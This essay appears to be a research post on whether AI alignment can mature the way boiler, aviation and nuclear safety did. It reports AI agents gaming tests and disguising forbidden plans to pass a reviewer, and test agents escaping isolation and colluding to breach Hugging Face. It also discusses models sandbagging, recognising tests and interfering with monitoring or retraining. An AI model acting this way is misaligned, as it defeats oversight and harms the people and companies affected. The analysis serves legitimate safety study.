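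On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI suggested that companies avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and install alarms that pause training automatically. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines did not cover the use of a model after training. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release.

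Safety engineers have criticised earlier attempts to borrow the safety case for AI as shallow. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York examined published proposals for AI safety cases and found that most concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they start the design and keep updating it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues observe that aircraft are safe because of decisions throughout their development, and "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

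Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in how the proposals choose hazards. One counts only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they ask whether giving a system the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage gets that large. Another proposal presents test results as direct support for a claim, without the argument that should connect them. Unlike carmakers, AI developers also have no industry standards from which to derive detailed requirements.

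Some of these complaints are mainly about departing from tradition. The British defence ministry's rejection of a technique, for example, doesn't show that the technique would be useless for AI. The complaint about finished models is much stronger, and OpenAI's guidelines on training address only part of it. Older industries have also had flawed safety cases. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case had missed the danger because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

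A safety case is only as good as its list of hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way of finding hazards. He recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, who wrote about steam boilers, developed. It has four steps:

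1. List the losses to prevent, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information they get back.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

For example, when an alarm goes off during a training run, the person on call might not pause the run, might pause it too late, or might restart it too early. Frequent false alarms could also teach staff to ignore real ones. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used the method on an ordinary computer service and found defects that had probably contributed to at least four major incidents.

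STPA transfers to AI better than the hazard reviews used in chemical plants, because it requires a diagram of the people and software around a model but not of the network inside it. For the same reason, developers can't use it to estimate how likely the model is to do something dangerous.

Nuclear-style risk thresholds have transferred least well. Farmer's limit for reactors set a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it sets thresholds by what a model can do and gives no maximum frequency for such harm. Nobody could reliably calculate that frequency. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) argues that learning which nuclear policies won't work for AI is itself useful.

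OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards at each limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would measure ability partly by perplexity, which is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that the figure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also doesn't measure danger and, as with GPT-4, reveals little about particular behaviours.

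### What the older engineers had

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is Steven Byrnes's reply to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thought AI could be made safe through the practices of other engineering fields, including writing a specification hundreds of pages long. Byrnes, an alignment researcher, used to work alongside engineers who built submarine missile guidance and space instruments.

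Byrnes says such engineers know exactly what the product should do and in what conditions. They can calculate its behaviour from its parts, and they design tests that produce detailed measurements to compare with these calculations. A mismatch shows that they overlooked something, even if the product passed the test. His colleagues' instrument for the Parker Solar Probe worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, although they could not have tested it there beforehand.

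He thinks this can't transfer directly. An AI that founds and runs an innovative company is valuable because it does things nobody has thought of, so nobody can specify in advance what it should do. A list of prohibitions wouldn't be enough, because a capable system can find loopholes in the wording, and nobody knows how to make it reliably follow the spirit of even one rule. But he also thinks some equivalent is essential, because the first highly capable systems with real power will operate in conditions that no safe test can reproduce. He suggests specifying a system's motives rather than its actions, but says he doesn't know how to do that.

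One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and another that current models mostly follow them. Byrnes distinguishes reliability in familiar conditions from robustness in new ones, and notes that nobody has built a language model that users can't trick into breaking its rules. Another reader suggested running many AI systems that check one another, as people build dependable institutions from undependable individuals. That might help, but copies of one model could share the same flaw, just as one maintenance crew can make the same mistake on two pumps.

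Drug trials show that deep understanding isn't always necessary. But doctors can limit a first trial to a few volunteers, and they agree on what counts as a patient getting better. Aircraft designers had to specify that an aircraft be "pleasant to fly", but pilots could tell them whether a particular one was. People supervising an AI system more capable than they are may not be able to tell whether its behaviour is good.

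### Placing alignment on the markers

The fifth marker is the hardest to assess because so little time has passed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The reported harm is small compared with that of a major bridge collapse, but developers keep changing their systems' design and giving them more to do.

| Maturity marker | Alignment in late 2026 | Years after 1960 | Years after 2020 |
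|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard recognised | Reached with Wiener's warning, 1960 | 0 | Already reached |
| Failure predictable before building | Not reached; tests find some faults after training | more than 66 | more than 6 |
| Binding standard | Partly reached; EU duties from 2025 and California's from 2026 cover procedures, with no numerical limit on risk | 65–66 | 5–6 |
| Independent investigation or inspection | Partly reached; outside testing since about 2023, mostly by invitation | about 63 | about 3 |
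| Low harm, sustained while designs change | Too early to tell | not reached | not reached |

Alignment has acquired rules and outside inspectors unusually early. In 1914, six years after the first death in an aeroplane, the United States had no federal law on flying and no air accident investigators. But very few people flew then, whereas Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

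## Whether AI can compress decades of safety research

Alignment researchers have an advantage that no older field had, because the systems they study can also do some of the research. If AI-assisted research, in which AI systems do a large share of the thinking, coding or experimenting, is fast enough, alignment might not take the decades that boiler, bridge and aircraft safety did.

### Ten failures with known tests

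In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce each of ten known faults in language models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing |
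| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measurable stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
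| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. An agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it. A monitor then checked the agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

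The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 out of 1 has closed 75 percent of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests for each failure using the geometric mean, which multiplies the results before taking a root. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero.

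The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and a researcher cost $150.

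Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could revise their methods after every score, whereas the human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is partly luck, since scores vary by chance. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

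In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This is encouraging because developers would need to use existing systems to align stronger successors, but the score covered only the same ten failures. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes their results better.

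### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on research that had no ready-made score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 in credit for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

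The human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering almost without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those in the original papers. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too quickly. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewing tools identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

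Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems. Still, two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might also do better.

Both experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the task. The agents working on the ten failures got a score after each attempt, while the agents writing papers had to judge their own progress.

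In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents study how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, two human researchers took about a week to close 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. So agents can make progress on a central alignment question once there is a way to score the results. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

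### How much faster AI companies are working

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. It did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

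These self-reported figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research advances. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said research was significantly faster with AI, but it did not yet believe there was a sustained doubling of pace compared with research without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

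METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate in November, based on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Anthropic compared its pace with working without AI and METR compared it with an earlier period.

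The METR figure is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR also warned that it had measured progress on tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the improvement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Some careful forecasters had expected less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

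METR measured how fast AI capabilities were improving, and alignment research may have sped up by more or less than that. Even if research stayed twice as fast, a forty-year task would still take twenty years. Cutting it to five would require AI to speed up nearly every part of the work.

### The slowest part

As happened with the Boeing 787, when engineers speed up one part of a project, the other parts set the schedule. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a project would take T years, and AI speeds up each part by a different factor, the new total is

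T × (share₁ / speed-up₁ + share₂ / speed-up₂ + …)

Suppose alignment would take 40 years without AI. Half of that is analysis, which AI makes 100 times faster, and 30 percent is experiments, which it makes five times faster. The last 20 percent is gathering operating experience and getting developers to adopt what works, which AI does not speed up at all. These shares are invented, but they show how the calculation works:

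40 × (0.5/100 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/1) = 0.2 + 2.4 + 8 = 10.6 years

AI makes the analysis, which is half the work, 100 times faster, but the whole project goes less than four times faster. Making the analysis 1,000 times faster would save only another two months. The last part takes eight years however good the AI researchers are.

The next table changes the share that AI can't speed up and keeps the same ratio of analysis to experiments in the rest.

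| Share not sped up | Total years | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.3 | 12.3 times |
| 10 percent | 6.9 | 5.8 times |
| 20 percent | 10.6 | 3.8 times |
| 40 percent | 18.0 | 2.2 times |
| 60 percent | 25.3 | 1.6 times |

Even if research had been instant, boilers would still have had an adoption lag of 78 years, whereas the rules for box-girder bridges took only months to write and enforce. Alignment could be closer to the bridges because a few companies build the leading models. Hundreds of millions of people also use these models, so some kinds of operating experience accumulate quickly. But nobody can gather operating experience with a system that doesn't exist yet. Anthropic similarly argues that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

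Speeding up one part of research can also slow another. At Anthropic, human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. If people have to check alignment research themselves, checking could become the slowest part.

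### Starting with what people can check

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers a way round this problem. Carlsmith, a philosopher, thinks developers should first aim for an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts, rather than go directly to an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build this, and he thinks it would be much easier. He proposes, roughly, to automate the research in this order:

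1. Automate the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof.
2. Use a great deal of that research to develop better ways of checking AI systems and their work, such as reading a model's internal activity or detecting deception.
3. Use those better checks to automate conceptual research, which people can now check mainly by thinking about it.

The ten failures belong to the first step, where the evidence is already fairly good. The third step might include deciding what would count as evidence that a system more capable than people has the right goals, a question no experiment settles directly.

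The history of medicine gives the plan some support. Randomised trials, a better method of checking treatments, did more for drug safety than most individual discoveries. But doctors could see whether patients recovered. The argument is weakest when it moves from experimental to conceptual research, because a method of checking that relies on the right answer eventually becoming clear may not work there.

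Carlsmith thinks using AI to speed up alignment research has a real chance of working but could easily fail. Alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train AI on and few experts to give feedback. Developers may also put too little effort into adapting AI to this research, or run out of time.

### Whether people could trust the results

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that AI systems could produce flawed alignment research that looks sound. Even if these systems do their best, people may be unable to judge much of their work, and human and AI reviewers might miss the same mistakes. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next system was aligned. This is worse than finding no solution, because a developer who knows the problem is unsolved can decide to wait.

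Faster research makes it harder to keep out flawed results. Suppose a field produces ten flawed results a year and reviewers catch nine of them. If AI multiplies the output by 100 and reviewers still catch the same share, 100 flawed results get through each year instead of one. A hundred times as many proposed cures for scurvy would not have helped the British navy much, because it couldn't tell which ones worked.

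Carlsmith accepts that people have less reason to trust research done by an AI than research done by a colleague. They usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to get the right answer, but they may not know this about an AI, which could be trying to please its reviewers or cheat on the test. Human researchers also disagree about which existing alignment work is good, so their judgement is not a very reliable check.

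An AI with goals of its own might sabotage the research or deliberately underperform. Relying on AI to solve alignment is therefore somewhat circular if only an aligned AI would do the work honestly. Carlsmith's plan weakens this objection because it needs trustworthy AI only at the level of the best human researchers, and people can check much of the early work without trusting whoever did it.

The experiments so far give only limited evidence about dishonesty, and little about how a more capable system would behave if it wanted to mislead its developers and knew how they check its work. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others it imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became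 a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their agents' records.

AI speeds up capability research as well, so alignment research could get faster and still fall further behind. Suppose that without AI help, dangerous systems are 20 years away and alignment needs 40 years, so researchers have half the time they need. If AI makes capability research five times faster and shortens alignment to 10.6 years, as in the example above, they have four years, which is less than 40 percent of the time they need.

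There is some reason to expect this imbalance. Developers can often measure a capability gain with a quick test, but Chen and colleagues point out that the harder alignment failures may appear only when agents work for days, which makes each experiment much longer. Capability research also has bottlenecks, including computing power and tasks whose results are hard to evaluate, and nobody has measured the two rates side by side.

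The outcome also depends on how companies divide their resources. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. The share was about 12 percent for AI-driven research. Companies can raise that share at any time. They can also slow their capability research, and Carlsmith considers slowing it extremely important even if automated alignment research works.

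## Whether alignment can learn from failure

Slowing capability research would give alignment researchers more years, but time alone did not make the older fields safe. Engineers spent much of it working out why things had failed. They could do so because a crashed Comet or a fallen bridge was a tolerable failure, one that leaves people able to investigate it and change the next design. Some people who study AI risk think the worst alignment failure would leave nobody able to do either. Their argument is:

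1. Some failures of very capable AI would be irrecoverable, because the system would kill everyone or take control permanently.
2. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on a system capable of doing that.
3. The older fields became safe by learning from failures they survived.
4. So alignment can't become safe in the same way.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2026) argues mainly for the first two premises. Yudkowsky points out that people can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to kill them. He argues that the dangerous system will differ from all of those in the respect that matters most, and that it will know this if it reasons well. He compares this to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. They might return the ten dollars because it isn't worth stealing.

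Nuclear engineers did not face this problem. In *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that after a reactor explodes, people elsewhere can study the accident and do better. They accept that alignment could be easier in one respect, because developers who fully understood their AI systems could choose how those systems think, whereas nobody can choose the physics of a reactor. But nobody understands AI systems nearly that well. They also don't expect AI to help much with alignment research, because an AI would already have to be very capable and very well aligned to be useful.

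Even if all three premises are true, researchers might still make AI safe in some other way, such as through theory. The Manhattan Project used theory to rule out one danger. Some of its physicists feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, a failure nobody could have learned from. Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million, according to Yudkowsky and Soares' *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*. His colleagues calculated that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite, and they were right. But in 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to release as much energy as about 6 million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons would, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. People who know the relevant physics can still get a calculation badly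 wrong, and alignment researchers have no equations comparable to those of physics.

### An easy problem with a fatal first mistake

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has drawn a scale of how hard alignment might be, from trivial through building a steam engine to the Apollo programme and beyond. Evan Hubinger thinks the problem is at the easy end if developers only have to train away misbehaviour that is easy to detect, and he expects them to manage it.

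But people can solve an easy problem by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors made it practical. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, which steam pumps had not needed, and according to a popular story he drove it into a wall. If the first mistake with a steam vehicle had killed everyone, building one would have been extremely dangerous, even though the engineering would have been no harder.

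Cugnot's vehicle moved at about walking pace, so he could find out that it needed brakes without doing much harm. AI developers can learn from failures this way only if each new danger first appears in a system too weak to make it fatal.

### How much weaker systems teach

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, agreed in 2022 that developers must get the critical step right the first time. But he expected them to learn a great deal beforehand from experiments on weaker systems. He was more worried about institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it builds the next system.

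Yudkowsky replies that people may not learn enough, and that he never claimed they would learn nothing. France learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that would probably have served it well in that war. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French expected an attack to be slow, and France had no second chance to extend its defences.

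Several readers of his essay objected that it doesn't estimate how much of what is learned from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of ability, and that work on the systems below that level can change the chance substantially. He and Yudkowsky agree that some steps will be critical, but disagree about how much carries over from weaker systems, which nobody has measured.

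### Failures that stay hidden

Developers can also survive a mistake without learning from it, if they never notice it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors. Customers have as many problems as before, but the executive can no longer see those problems on the dashboard.

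Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect. If people reward an AI for answers that look good, the training corrects the faults they notice and favours the ones they miss. This can happen even if the system is weak and isn't trying to deceive anyone. The 2025 training by OpenAI and Apollo Research may be a partial example, because it reduced secret rule-breaking in tests but also made the models more likely to mention that they were being tested.

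He also uses the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and slowly poisoned people for decades. A laboratory test of the fuel would not have revealed this harm. But the example is weakened by the early evidence of danger. Refinery workers died of lead poisoning in 1924 and doctors warned about the fuel the following year, so much of the delay was an adoption lag. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that increased the risk of heart attacks, is probably a better example of harm that stayed hidden because it looked like an ordinary illness.

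### One attempt at Mars

Space engineers come closest to working under the conditions Yudkowsky describes, because nobody can physically repair a probe after launch. The first six spacecraft intended for Mars, five Soviet and one American, failed between 1960 and 1964. Mariner 4 then flew past the planet in 1965. None of the 15 spacecraft that the Soviet Union launched towards Mars by 1973 fully succeeded, while NASA had a better but uneven record.

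| NASA's main spacecraft for Mars | Launched | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–75 | 8 | 6 |
| 1992–99 | 5 | 2 |
| 2001–20 | 9 | 9 |

The bad years began with the loss of Mars Observer, an $813 million spacecraft that stopped transmitting in 1993, three days before it should have entered orbit. According to Yudkowsky, the best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry, but no test on the ground could reproduce 11 months of weightlessness.

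In 1999 NASA lost an orbiter because one team's software gave thruster figures in imperial units and another team's read them as metric. A few months later it lost a lander, probably because the engines shut down too early. To save money, NASA had built the lander to send no data during its descent, so investigators could not confirm the cause. They found that the programme had too little money, too few staff and too little testing. NASA then cancelled its next lander, tested later ones more thoroughly and had them send data during descent.

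Each probe gets one attempt, but NASA could try again after a failure. After losing Mars Observer, it sent copies of several of the instruments on another spacecraft, which reached Mars in 1997. NASA's record since 2001 therefore owes a lot to earlier failures that it survived and could learn from. Even so, nine successes in nine attempts show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 28 percent.

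Viking 1 is a better precedent for getting something right the first time, since it landed safely in 1976 on NASA's first attempt. Mariner 4 had shown that the Martian atmosphere was much thinner than many scientists had thought, and controllers moved the landing site after photographs from orbit showed rough ground. But Mariner 4 had measured the atmosphere Viking would land in, whereas alignment researchers who study a weak AI system can't measure the stronger one that comes later.

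Engineers could also correct mistakes on Viking 1 after launch by sending it new software by radio, but only while they could still contact it. In November 1982 they sent an update for its battery that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and nobody ever contacted it again. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair mechanism can't fix a fault that disables it. This applies to AI developers who plan to retrain a model if it misbehaves, because a capable model with the wrong goals might interfere with the monitoring or the retraining.

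Yudkowsky and Soares report that NASA allows at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a crewed flight. They contrast this limit with an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation. Even the lower figure is 27 times NASA's limit, and it applies to people who have not volunteered for the risk.

### Many checks and small steps

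Sam Bowman, who works on alignment at Anthropic, accepts that researchers probably won't understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether an attempt will work. In *Putting up Bumpers*, he proposes relying on catching failures instead. Developers would train a model and examine it with perhaps half a dozen largely independent methods, such as reading its internal activity and trying to provoke misbehaviour. If any method gave a warning, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release.

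If six checks each miss 30 percent of misaligned models, and their misses are independent, about one misaligned model in 1,400 gets past all six. But if 5 percent of misaligned models can recognise every test and behave well in it, about one in 20 gets past them all.

Repeated attempts add another difficulty. Suppose a fraction a of training attempts produce an aligned model, the checks pass every aligned model, and they also pass a fraction m of misaligned ones. If developers keep trying until a model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is

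(1 − a)m / (a + (1 − a)m)

With m at 1 in 100, the chance is about 1 percent if half of all attempts produce an aligned model, but about 50 percent if only 1 in 100 do. The same checks can therefore be excellent or nearly useless, depending on how well training already works. Bowman acknowledges this and warns that too many attempts with the same checks would eventually select for a model that can evade them.

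He intends the method for systems that are about as capable as human experts. Its main assumptions are that developers can detect misalignment and that they can correct it, and he expects both to start failing with systems that reason much better than people. He hopes the earlier systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. His proposal is a good answer to the claim that developers can't learn before the critical step, but it leaves the critical step to later work.

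In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, Joshua Clymer (writing as joshc, 2025) tries to make that step smaller. He thinks AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and he thinks the arguments fit any probability between 10 and 90 percent. In his account, as in Carlsmith's plan, people need to align only the first systems that can match human researchers. Those systems would align slightly more capable successors, which would do the same, so no system would have to supervise one vastly more intelligent than itself. As evidence that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, he notes that models trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages.

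Small steps help only if they reduce the risk by more than they reduce the size of the jump. Suppose one large jump has a 40 percent chance of ending in disaster, and developers divide it into ten. If each step has a tenth of the risk, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁰ ≈ 34 percent

which is hardly an improvement. If developers can inspect each system and correct it before they continue, and this cuts the risk to 0.4 percent per step, the total is about 4 percent. Clymer's case therefore depends on how much developers and their AI systems learn between steps. A reader of his post also objected that it assumes the first trustworthy system, which is a large part of the problem.

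### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the first premise. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI is a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, and that its effects will spread over decades. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled that out.

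They expect ordinary caution to catch most failures early. In their example, a robot that was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and stole them would be switched off and redesigned long before anyone gave it an important job. They treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, and say AI can help detect it. For failures that get through, they recommend measures that limit the damage whatever its cause, such as better computer security, early warnings and incident reports.

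Resilience is useful even if they are wrong about the size of the risk, because it makes more failures tolerable. Their account of early failures works less well for a system that behaves differently once it has power, because such a system would do well in unimportant jobs. They also think the risks arise mainly when people put AI to use rather than while companies develop it. But the most serious incident of 2026 happened during a test inside a company, before anyone had decided to release the model.

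### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, running copies of each model as separate agents. The agents got out of the test environment, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained some private data. Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating with one another and that 700 of them worked together on the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

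OpenAI investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face, as did METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI's 37-page report and the outside groups' 91-page report both came out on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The reports appeared about six weeks after the attack, much faster than a typical air accident investigation. But OpenAI limited the outside review to events between 7 and 13 July. Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and a reader of the outside report wanted the access and independence that air accident investigators have.

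The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Many agents already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject them, so the attack didn't improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI also found that similar cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during earlier training, which had rewarded some of the cheating.

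As at Three Mile Island, people had seen part of the problem beforehand. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how serious this behavior was. The monitoring that OpenAI used on much of its other work was not running on this test. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

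OpenAI paused part of its training and isolated its test systems more strictly. It now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share security tools, partly because Hugging Face had been unable to use leading American models to defend itself.

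The breach followed dozens of smaller incidents that METR had documented across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to record every incident and investigate the worst. Airlines and nuclear utilities became safer after they began to share incident reports.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the breach, and that talk of agents with intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. She is probably right that better isolation and monitoring would have stopped these agents. But that doesn't explain why they attacked another company, and OpenAI's own findings about its training suggest that the attack was partly an alignment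 failure.

### What it teaches about stronger systems

The breach is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, in which the first serious sign of misalignment is also the last. OpenAI's agents cooperated, cheated and attacked a company while they were still too weak to do lasting damage, so people could study what they did. Some of what OpenAI learned applies however capable the next system is. A stronger model would still need monitoring during tests, and managers would still need to hear about warnings.

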